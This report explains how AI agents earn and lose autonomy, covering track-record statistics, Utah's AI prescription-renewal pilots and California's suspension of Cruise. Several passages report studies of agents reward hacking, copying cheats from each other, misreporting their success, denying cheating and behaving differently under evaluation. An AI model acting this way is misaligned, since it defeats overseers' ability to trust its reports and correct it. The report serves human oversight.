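| Who or what demotes | Software | Software | Software |
| How permission returns | The formula and a new human authorisation | A sustained score | New or restored evidence |

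### The rule of three

None of these designs settles how many successes are enough. The basic calculation assumes that an agent fails on a fixed share f of its runs and that the runs are independent, like tosses of one coin. The chance of no failures in n runs is then (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

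Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so f ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Utah's threshold for AI prescription renewals is 250 cases. After that many clean runs, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.2%, so an agent that corrects 100 records a night could still be getting more than one wrong a night. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. The agent may be much better than the bound, or even perfect, but 250 clean runs are not enough to show that.

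With one failure, the calculation includes the chance of no failures and the chance of exactly one: (1 − f)ⁿ + n × f × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05. The solution is about 4.7/n, which is more than 50% higher than the bound with no failures.

| Failures | Approximate bound | After 250 runs | Runs needed to show less than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.2% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.9% | 4,700 |
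| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.5% | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 3.1% | 7,800 |

AWS's window is short by this measure. Fifty clean actions show only that the failure rate is below about 6%. The score has to hold for a whole window, so about 100 actions may count towards a promotion, but that lowers the bound only to 3%.

The retailer's currency agent has a longer record, with 12 rejected corrections out of 6,000, which gives a bound of about 0.32%. All 12 involved orders paid in two currencies, and the agent now leaves those orders to staff. Starting a new count after this exclusion takes effect is safer than deleting the 12 failures and treating the rest as a clean record. Deleting them would cut the bound to 0.05%, but people can usually find something that a dozen failures have in common once they have seen them.

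A rule that promotes an agent after an unbroken streak of successes, however long that takes, has a worse flaw, because almost any agent will eventually get one by luck. An agent that fails once in 100 runs will, on average, complete 250 clean runs in a row after about 1,100 runs. An agent that fails twice as often needs about 7,800, which at 100 a night takes less than three months. To avoid this, the company can decide in advance which runs will count, and require a longer test after a failure instead of restarting the same one.

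### When 6,000 runs are worth 60

The 6,000 corrections happened on 60 nights. If one bad import file can spoil a whole night's work, corrections made on the same night are not independent. In the extreme case, where each night's corrections all succeed or all fail, 60 clean nights show only that fewer than about 5% of nights will go wrong. The right bound probably lies between that and the bound for 6,000 independent runs.

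Finance staff already check 20 corrections each morning before payments start, so they would notice at once if everything had gone wrong overnight. Because of this check, the track record mainly has to rule out scattered errors, which a small sample can easily miss.

Pooling the records of several agents can mislead for the same reason. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see each other's work. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Fifty agents that share a workspace might therefore all have clean records until one finds a way to cheat and others copy it.

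Easy cases can also inflate a record. If 240 of 250 clean runs were ordinary refunds and ten involved two currencies, the ten alone show only that the failure rate on two-currency cases is below about 26%. The overall bound of 1.2% still holds if future work has the same mixture, but not if staff kept the difficult cases for themselves before the promotion and hand them over afterwards.

Even a long record is weak evidence about rare disasters. An agent that deletes the refund table once in 10,000 runs has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 runs without doing it. If the company then runs it 100 times a night, it should expect a deletion about every 100 nights. This is why *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls for stricter controls on actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database, than on actions such as drafting an email. The company can prevent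 these deletions without thousands of test runs by giving the agent a login that cannot delete tables.

### Failures that nobody counts

A clean record may mean that the agent made no mistakes or that the reviewer stopped checking. If a reviewer catches only a share d of the errors, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs rises from 3/n to 3/(n × d). The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers caught errors at that rate, 250 approvals without an objection would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 9%. Refund records may be easier to check than shell commands, but a company should measure what share of errors its reviewers catch before it relies on their approvals.

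*The Digital Apprentice* recommends occasionally planting known errors to see whether reviewers notice them. If staff catch 40 out of 50, the upper bound on the agent's error rate after 250 clean runs is about 1.5% instead of 1.2%. AWS tests the agent by adding artificial requests, whose correct responses are known, to the live work and checking whether the agent uses the right tools in the right order. A company that lets people approve actions would need both kinds of test.

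Agents' own reports are a poor substitute for checking. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it could not convert. That rate is higher than the 1.2% bound from 250 clean runs, so a reviewer who reads only the summaries could not establish a bound that low. Asking the agent may not help either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

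Automatic checks can also count cheating as success. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited how 22 models passed a cybersecurity benchmark. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% without cheating. Telling the models not to cheat reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Cheating may be more likely on such benchmarks than in refund work, because there is a hidden answer to find. Still, any company that counts passes automatically needs to consider how an agent could pass without doing the job.

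Outsiders can rarely tell whether a vendor has dealt with this. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37 of them, but independent validation of the results was clearly visible in only four. Companies may have controls they do not publish, so the audit is better evidence of what a buyer can verify than of what controls exist. Still, a buyer relying on a vendor's success rate should ask who decided which runs were successes.

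### A different agent after the promotion

The calculation holds only if the agent that earned the record is the one that will act. A new model breaks this assumption, so a model update needs its own decision. The difference between models can be large. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published figures from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the share of runs in which agents built on each of 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the other end, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

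Models from the same vendor also differ. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, although Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so small gaps in the ranking are weak evidence of a real difference. These rates come from test scenarios, and a refund agent with narrow tools may have fewer chances to cheat, but a retailer could not have predicted one model's rate from another's record.

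AWS's design reruns a set of tests whenever someone changes the agent's instructions, configuration or tools. A single unauthorised tool call in a hostile test case blocks the release. AWS does not describe resetting the agent's score afterwards, so a changed agent would apparently keep the tier the previous version earned.

Agents that learn have the same problem in a milder form. In *The Digital Apprentice*, each human correction can influence the agent's later answers within hours, so older windows measure a slightly different agent. That is a good reason to judge by the latest window, but 100 outputs are too few to show that the failure rate is low. With two corrections in 100, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6%, three times the rate the retailer in the example thought it was accepting.

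People also watch an agent less closely after promotion. Before it, a person checks every output, so the whole track record comes from an agent under observation. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents have no hidden agenda, but they cite experiments in which models detected that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour. More approved runs cannot resolve this concern, because people watch those too. Spot checks after promotion can help if the agent cannot tell which actions people will check. But this kind of supervision may be getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

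### Promoting slowly and demoting fast

A short record, such as 50 checked actions, is enough to justify demoting an agent but far from enough to justify promoting one. Suppose a rule demotes the currency agent after two errors in 50 checked actions. If the agent's failure rate has jumped to 10%, the rule has a 97% chance of catching it in the next 50 checks. If the rate is still 1%, the rule has about a 9% chance of demoting it wrongly.

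A mistaken demotion gives staff some extra work until someone reviews it, but a mistaken promotion can harm customers until someone notices. Software can therefore demote an agent on uncertain evidence, while a promotion can wait until a person has asked how the team chose the runs and who checked them.

However, automatic demotion depends on people continuing to check the agent's outputs. *The Digital Apprentice* uses the rate of human corrections as one trigger, but on the top tier people step in only for exceptions, so the rate could fall simply because nobody is reading the outputs. If finance staff keep checking 20 of the agent's 100 corrections each morning and the failure rate rises to 5%, they have a 64% chance of finding an error on the first day and about a 95% chance within three days. By then the agent would have made about 15 errors.

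A demotion rule can also be triggered when a person would see that the agent had done nothing wrong. AWS's system moves an agent down when it detects an attempt to hijack the agent with planted instructions. If a customer pasted a known attack phrase into a complaint, the system might move the refund agent down a tier even if the agent had ignored the phrase. The company would need a way to restore the agent quickly after a false alarm. A person should still make that decision, because automatic restoration would let the agent act again before anyone had found out what went wrong.

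When agents share their work, demoting only the one that cheated may not be enough. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. The demotion should cover every agent that could have seen the cheat, at least until someone has checked their recent work.

### Who sets the threshold

The rule of three gives the failure rate that a record can rule out, but the acceptable rate depends on how much a failure costs compared with a review. Suppose the retailer spends $1 in staff time to approve each correction, and a wrong correction does $100 of damage. Review then saves money only if it prevents more than one error per 100 corrections. The agent needs about 300 clean runs to show that its error rate is lower than that. In general, the number of clean runs needed is three times the loss from a failure, divided by the cost of one review.

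Inattentive reviewers affect this calculation less than one might expect. The record includes only the errors that reviewers caught, and those are the only additional errors that would get through if the company stopped the reviews. The 300 runs are therefore a fair test of whether these reviews are worth keeping, but not of whether the agent is reliable. A company that confused the two might never look for a better check.

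For a mistake that costs $1 million, the same formula gives three million clean runs, which would take 82 years at 100 a night. The retailer could not realistically collect a track record long enough to justify dropping the review. It would have to limit the damage instead, by removing the dangerous permission or by making sure that staff can restore what the agent deletes.

So someone who knows what a failure costs and is accountable for it must set the threshold. For the retailer, that is the finance director. The engineer who wants the agent promoted can supply the record but should not set the threshold, and neither should the vendor, which does not know what a wrong refund costs. Someone who handles complaints should help define failure, and the definition should include errors that hurt only the customer.

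Whoever decides whether to promote the agent should set the required number of clean runs before the count begins. They should also define in advance what a failure is, which cases count and which changes restart the count. Otherwise, a team that already has 250 clean runs will find it easy to argue that 250 is enough.

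## A state regulator and a medical board: AI prescription renewals in Utah

Patients bear most of the harm when an AI agent wrongly renews a prescription, which is a good reason to let a public body decide when the agent may act. Two public bodies in Utah have disagreed about how to make that decision. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend rules for companies that want to test AI, and the Medical Licensing Board advises the officials who license doctors. In January 2026 the office announced that an agent built by the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions. In April the board asked the state to suspend the pilot.

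The arrangement is a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator sets aside particular rules for one company, for a limited time and under supervision. The results are meant to show whether the rules should change for everyone. Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run such tests. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Office cannot approve a test unless the agency that regulates the field also signs. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing.

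### The rules Utah set aside

In October 2025, the three parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which runs for 12 months. It allows Doctronic's agent to authorise prescription renewals directly with a pharmacist, and the Division promises not to treat this as unlicensed practice. It also relaxes some rules for remote care, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to the patient.

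Another waiver protects doctors. Each renewal carries the name of a licensed physician who works with Doctronic. The Division agreed not to discipline that physician for unprofessional conduct merely because they were the named prescriber, provided they relied on the agent and had no direct contact with the patient. The Office's FAQ describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with this waiver. Patients can still sue, and federal law still applies.

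The agreement's drug list has 192 entries, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes, depression and birth control. It also includes blood thinners, where a mistake can be serious. The agent can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot start a new drug or change a dose. The list excludes controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them. The Office has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

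To get a renewal, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The agent checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It then recommends renewal or passes the case to a physician. Pharmacists can see that an AI system produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

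The agreement divides authority as follows.

| Power | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Propose the safety protocol | Doctronic |
| Waive the rules | The Office and the Division, together |
| Supply the evidence | Doctronic, in monthly reports |
| Amend the safety protocol | The Office's director, in writing, after consulting the Division |
| End the agreement | The Office or Doctronic, at any time and for any reason |
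| Receive the benchmark results | The Office and the medical board |

The monthly reports cover how many requests the agent accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, any complaints, and a random sample of cases with names removed. Doctronic must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", but it may not hear about much of that harm. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the doctor who wrote the original prescription gets no alert when Doctronic renews it. If that doctor later treats a side effect, they may not know whom to tell, although the renewal appears in the Surescripts history.

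Someone also needs to check whether published terms are followed. In its proposal, which is part of the agreement, Doctronic promised that patients would pay nothing for identity checks. Medical Economics (2026) reported a $4 fee per renewal, which the company said covered verifying identity and retrieving medical records. The Office's director may have approved the change in writing, but a patient who read the agreement would not expect the charge.

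### From every renewal to one in ten

Part 3C of the safety protocol sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests approved, agreement with physicians, successful transmission |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
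| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

During phase one the agent only advises, because a physician must approve each renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. The agent starts acting in phase two, when a patient could collect the medicine before any physician has looked at the case.

Two other accounts of the phases differ from the signed text. Medical Economics gives the first threshold as 250 decisions in each drug class, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in phase two. But the Office later changed the first threshold, and each medication group now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance.

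Requiring 250 reviewed renewals in each drug group is a substantial improvement. Only five of the 192 entries on the drug list are in the class that prevents blood clots. If patients had requested every drug equally often, the first 250 renewals overall would have included six or seven from that class, and the agent could then have renewed those drugs without prior review. If the new groups match the list's nine classes, physicians will have to check 2,250 renewals before every group can advance. Six or seven renewals without an error would have established almost nothing about the agent's reliability with a class of drugs, while 250 would still leave room for an error rate of about 1%.

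The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure but sets no pass marks. Under its terms, an agent would complete its 250 cases whether physicians agreed with it 80% or 99% of the time. The Office has to approve each move to phase two, and the state has promised that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" first. Without a number, the Office would have to decide what counts as consistent after seeing the results, while the company waits for an answer.

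One of the benchmarks, the share of requests the agent approves, is also a poor measure of safety, because Doctronic could raise it by making the agent less cautious.

Phase three would make errors harder to find. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 renewals in a month and gets ten wrong. If physicians review 5% of the renewals, they have about a 60% chance of seeing none of the ten. At 10%, the chance is still about 35%. Sampling can eventually reveal a persistent fault, but it does little to protect the patients affected in the first few weeks.

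### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The table converts the percentages into cases for every 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| **Agent recommended renewal** | **720** |
| The first physician agreed | 655 |
| The first physician wanted more information, but a second thought renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Neither physician thought the information sufficient | 22 |
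| **Agent passed the case to a physician** | **280** |
| The physician agreed that this was appropriate | 193 |
| The physician thought the agent overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the results "very reasonable" and pointed out that patients whose requests the agent declined got an appointment with a human clinician.

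The 97% is less informative than the 91%, because a second opinion could only improve the agent's score. The second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had wanted more information, and usually sided with the agent. If second physicians had also reviewed the cases where the first agreed with the agent, and had questioned 5% of them, both physicians would have endorsed only about 86% of the agent's recommendations.

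*Healthcare AI*, a set of State of Utah slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the agent as often as with each other. That may be true, but the published percentages can't establish it. Testing it would require two physicians to review the same random sample of cases without seeing each other's answers.

The sample was small, according to Fierce Healthcare, and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. A company physician who keeps asking for more information delays the company's move to phase two. Nothing suggests that the physicians requested less information for this reason, but the state is right to have begun an independent evaluation. Reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered, so if the agent failed to ask about a symptom, the physician might have had no way of knowing about it.

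About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents in a status note titled *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses. The Office thought typical users were unlikely to come to harm, but it did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited. Because a physician checked every renewal, the lack of incidents mainly shows that the combination of agent and physician worked.

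Physicians thought 31% of the agent's refusals were overly cautious. The Office welcomed that caution in a new system and said of greater leniency, "we aren't rushing to see that happen," according to TechTarget. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients who are waiting for medicine, but the results so far come from the more cautious version. The safety protocol provides for regular updates and does not require the count of 250 to restart after an update.

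### Suspension requested and refused

The medical board objected partly because nobody had consulted it. In a letter of 20 April, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Yet under the agreement, signed six months earlier, the board was to receive the benchmark results.

They argued on medical grounds that a renewal is a decision rather than paperwork, because it gives a doctor the chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or new drug interaction, and check that the medicine still works. Without that reassessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment "for months or years." The board asked the state to suspend the programme immediately, pending further discussion.

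The state refused the next day. The heads of the Office and the Division wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They described the board's role as advisory and claimed that the Office had "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot." They also complained that the board members had written their letter outside a public meeting.

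Their best argument was that a licensed physician was already approving every renewal, so suspending the AI in April would have removed a system that only advised and given patients little added protection. But this doesn't address the board's concern about phases two and three, when no physician would have to approve a renewal first. The agreement had already given the Office the power to allow that, so the board had good reason to object before the Office used it.

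Other groups took the board's side. In May the consumer organisation Public Citizen (2026) supported the board's call for suspension. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, and its Utah chapter wrote to the board, urging it to press for strong safeguards, continued physician oversight and care that met established medical standards. The board shared the College's concerns but could not change the agreement.

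By August, the Office's director, Zach Boyd, was describing a joint working group with the board. Board members now meet the Office regularly and comment on proposals before approval, though the board still has no veto. The state has asked the board to help assess about 40 proposals.

### Where the pilots stand

Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in phase one after seven months. The Office's undated FAQ describes the new threshold for each medication group but does not report that any group has passed it. It lists the pilot's term as October 2025 to October 2026 and says the Office decides whether to continue it, but does not announce a continuation. There is therefore no public evidence that Utah has yet allowed Doctronic's agent to move from advising to acting for any drug.

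Utah has meanwhile approved other pilots. In *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, Vaidya (2026) reported three new ones in October that could eventually lead to treatment without human review.

| Company | What the agent may do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric medicines | No antipsychotics or benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives); passes the case to a clinician at signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy |
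| August AI | Renew existing prescriptions | No new drugs, dose changes or controlled substances |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose acne and issue first prescriptions | Adults only; treatments applied to the skin; no severe acne |
| Expect Fitness | Design pelvic-floor exercise and care plans for women | Conservative physical therapy only |

The last three were added in October. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported on 8 October that August AI and Expect Fitness had not begun, while Nolla's pilot had launched in September. A physician approves each prescription for the pilot's first 100 patients. For the next 500, the agent can prescribe by itself and a physician reviews the cases daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

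Nolla's agent has a wider task than Doctronic's because it has to diagnose the patient, whereas a renewal starts from a doctor's diagnosis. The Office treats Nolla's task as a separate class of action with its own agreement, and the agent can choose only from treatments approved in advance.

The later pilots also have clearer tests. The Utah Department of Commerce describes Legion's threshold as over 98% agreement with physicians across the first 250 requests, then over 99% across the next 1,000. Doctronic's early results would fail that test on either the 91% or the 97% figure. The two companies may count agreement differently, but a regulator that passed one at 91% and failed the other at the same rate would need to explain why.

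For pilots like Nolla's, which start new treatments, the Office's FAQ sets the threshold at 95% and allows no case in which the agent missed a condition that should have stopped it. The lower figure may be reasonable for acne creams, since the likely harm is smaller. The FAQ also requires two independent physicians to approve each prescription in the first stage, though ASCO AI in Oncology mentions only one.

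The agent can also lose its authority faster in these pilots. The company must report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, which pauses the agent's authority and restores physician review of every case. Doctronic's agreement requires it to report harm but sets no deadline, and the Office would have to decide whether to step in.

### Whose judgment should count

The board's medical argument depends on what an ordinary renewal involves. If a doctor usually reassesses the patient, an agent that only asks questions could be worse. But Doctronic's proposal describes clinicians who often renew without any contact with the patient, and the agent's questions might improve on that. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the advantages of giving the agent access to a patient's existing health record with what prescribers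 across the United States routinely know when they renew, as part of deciding whether to require that access. Neither the board's letter nor the state's reply gives figures for how often an ordinary renewal catches a problem, and such figures would do more to settle the argument than either side's description of good practice.

A medical board is also more likely to hear from a patient harmed by a bad prescription than from one who ran out of blood-pressure pills because no doctor was available. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Matt Pavelle, the company's other co-founder, attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to people not taking their medicine, and about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. His company sells a remedy, and cheaper or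 faster renewals would address only some of those difficulties. Still, delays harm patients too, and the Office's data on refusals and waiting times could reveal that harm.

Each body has interests that could bias it. All 11 signatories were doctors or physician assistants, whose work the agent might partly replace, though many doctors would happily give up the paperwork. The Office's aims include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public. In April the state wrote that it did "not promote any private company", but in January the Utah Department of Commerce had published an announcement titled *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. As with the Department of Energy before Piper Alpha, there is no evidence here that officials knowingly put the industry ahead of safety. But a successful pilot would serve both innovation and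 public protection, while a suspension would serve only public protection.

Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene. But Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state sandbox cannot waive federal law and that Nolla's agent might count as a medical device. If federal officials or a court later agreed, Utah's permission might not have been enough on its own.

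Accountability is also uncertain. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that a doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for any harm, but that it is unclear whether the company behind an AI would be. Courts have not settled the question. The state's slides list Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group, which makes her doubts more telling. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, which may help an injured patient get compensated but doesn't show the public which official is accountable for letting the agent act.

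Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. Bressman and other experts at the university don't oppose AI prescribing but want standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Utah is considering something similar, and one model in its slides combines federally evaluated training, a "digital residency" under state monitoring and continuing enforcement by the Division. For doctors in training, neither their own judgement nor their employer's need for staff determines when they are ready to practise unsupervised.

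Utah could apply the same principle without giving the board control of the whole programme. The Office would still choose which rules to waive and could still stop a pilot at any time. But before a medication group left phase one, clinicians chosen by the board and independent of the company would review the cases and could refuse to let the group advance. The board must act through public meetings, which would be a serious handicap in an emergency but matters much less for a decision that can wait a month.

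A veto could also let the board block every pilot indefinitely. To prevent that, the agreement could set the pass mark in advance and give the reviewers 30 days to approve the move or identify the cases that justify a refusal. Doctronic's agreement has no pass mark, so one would have to be added first.

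## Driverless-car permits in California and the suspension of Cruise

Driverless cars can injure people who never agreed to use one. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lets companies remove the driver in stages, much as Utah plans to do with the physicians who check prescription renewals. The DMV can also require a company to put drivers back. It did so with Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, in October 2023, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

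### Three permits and a licence to charge fares

The California DMV's current rules, adopted in April 2026, require a company to obtain three permits in a fixed order (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Under the earlier rules, a company could apply to deploy its cars without having held a testing permit (Mondaq, *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load*).

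Each permit specifies the car's operational design domain, the roads, speeds, hours and weather in which it may drive itself. The table gives the main requirements for ordinary cars, from the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* on testing and its *Order to Adopt* on deployment.

| Permit | Who sits in the driver's seat | What the company needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver who can take over | Tests under controlled conditions; a safety case; proof that it can pay $5 million in damages |
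| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 miles with a test driver throughout the operating area; a safety case; reports of crashes, hard braking and system failures; a plan for police and firefighters |
| Deployment to the public | Nobody | 50,000 driverless miles throughout the operating area; a safety case; a year's reports of crashes, hard braking and cars stuck in traffic |

A company testing heavy trucks must drive them 500,000 miles at each of the two testing stages. A company with ordinary cars must drive another 25,000 test miles and submit an updated safety case before it can add new streets or longer hours. Testing permits last two years, but deployment permits have no expiry date.

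To charge for rides, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates businesses that carry passengers for money. The commission requires a valid DMV permit and a passenger safety plan that covers, for example, how riders can reach the company's staff during a trip.

The mileage minimums are low for a large fleet. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) cites an estimate that Cruise's cars drove 790,000 miles in six months. At that rate, they would have covered 50,000 miles in under 12 days. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a particular kind of failure shows only that it happens less than about once in 17,000 miles. The DMV sets no maximum number of crashes. It must be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", a term that Inside Global Tech notes the rules do not define. The decision therefore rests mostly on the safety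 case, which the company writes, although the DMV may consult outside experts about it.

### San Francisco's objections

In June 2022 the commission gave Cruise the state's first permission to charge for driverless rides. It covered 30 cars on selected streets between 10 pm and 6 am, at no more than 30 mph and not in heavy rain or fog (CPUC announcement). That December, Cruise asked to extend the paid service to the whole city at any hour. It could already give free driverless rides on those terms (CPUC 2023), so the request was mainly for permission to charge fares, which give a company much more reason to run a large fleet.

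The city's transport agencies and the Mayor's Office on Disability opposed the request. Between late May and December 2022, people called 911 about 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars, most of them Cruise's. Cruise cars also held up buses, obstructed a fire department vehicle and ran over a fire hose. The city wanted the commission to set measures of readiness and publish the data before any expansion. It also wanted to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in steps.

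Commission staff found the protest invalid because it reopened an earlier decision and relied on policy objections. The commissioners called the incidents concerning, but their earlier decision had set no performance thresholds, and they regarded the cars' technical safety as the DMV's responsibility. After six and a half hours of public comment (Ionescu, *California Approves Autonomous Cars Over Local Concerns*, 2023), they approved the expansion on 10 August 2023. The vote was 3 to 1, and the city then asked the commission to put the decision on hold (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, 2023).

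The commission treated the two sides' evidence unequally. San Francisco had calculated that Cruise's cars had far more injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The commission reasonably rejected the comparison because 790,000 miles was too short a record. But it also found Cruise's safety record encouraging based on five collisions without injuries under one permit, which is thin evidence too. One commissioner, John Reynolds, acknowledged that the data to compare the cars with human drivers did not yet exist. Because the data were inconclusive, the result depended on who had the burden of proof, which the commission's rules placed on the city.

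### Twenty feet

At about 9.30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk at 5th and Market Streets. The pedestrian fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard, ran over them and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath. It travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 mph before it stopped again.

The next day, Cruise described the collision to the California DMV and the CPUC. The DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) and the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) give the regulators' accounts of what followed.

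| October 2023 | At the DMV | At the commission |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd | Cruise shows a video that ends at the first stop, and does not mention that the car moved again | Cruise telephones an analyst and describes only the first stop |
| 5th | | Staff request the video |
| 11th | | Staff learn that the DMV is trying to get a longer video |
| 13th | The full video arrives | |
| 19th | | The full video arrives |
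| 24th | The DMV suspends Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits | Cruise's permission to carry passengers without a driver is suspended automatically |

The DMV found out about the second movement from another government agency. On the day of the suspension, Cruise wrote on its blog that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators, including the full video. The commission analyst who handled the request for the video swore that Cruise had never offered it to her unprompted (Dilgassa, 2023).

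### How the DMV demoted Cruise

The suspension came 22 days after the collision and 11 days after the DMV received the full video. By 11 October at the latest, the DMV knew that its first video was incomplete, yet Cruise kept its permits for almost two more weeks. The delay came from finding out what had happened and deciding what to do, since the order took effect as soon as the DMV signed it. Police could then impound any car operated in violation of the order. Cruise could request a hearing, which the DMV would have to hold within 21 days, but the cars had to stay off the road in the meantime.

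The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit on two legal grounds. It found that Cruise's vehicles were not safe for the public, based on how the car had behaved, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. A separate order on driverless testing, California DMV's *Order of Suspension*, treated Cruise's omission itself as an unreasonable risk to the public.

One serious event was enough for the DMV to suspend Cruise's permits. It did not have to show that Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers, which nobody could have established with the available data. The second ground would arguably have justified a suspension even if the car's behaviour had been a freak accident, because a regulator that depends on a company's reports cannot judge whether its cars are safe once it knows that the reports leave things out.

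Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver, according to TipRanks' *California DMV suspends driverless testing permit for Cruise, Bloomberg says*, so it went back to the first permit and could still collect evidence. The DMV set no end date and left it to Cruise to show that it had corrected the problems. The automatic link between the two permissions also worked well, because the paid rides stopped without the commission having to hold its own vote.

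Under the current rules, the DMV can still suspend a permit immediately over misrepresentation, but a suspension based on how the cars drive now requires an "imminent hazard". That could make the DMV slower to act on a single ambiguous incident. But the rules also let it impose smaller restrictions, such as fewer cars, shorter hours, a smaller area or a driver back in the seat, which should make it easier to act early.

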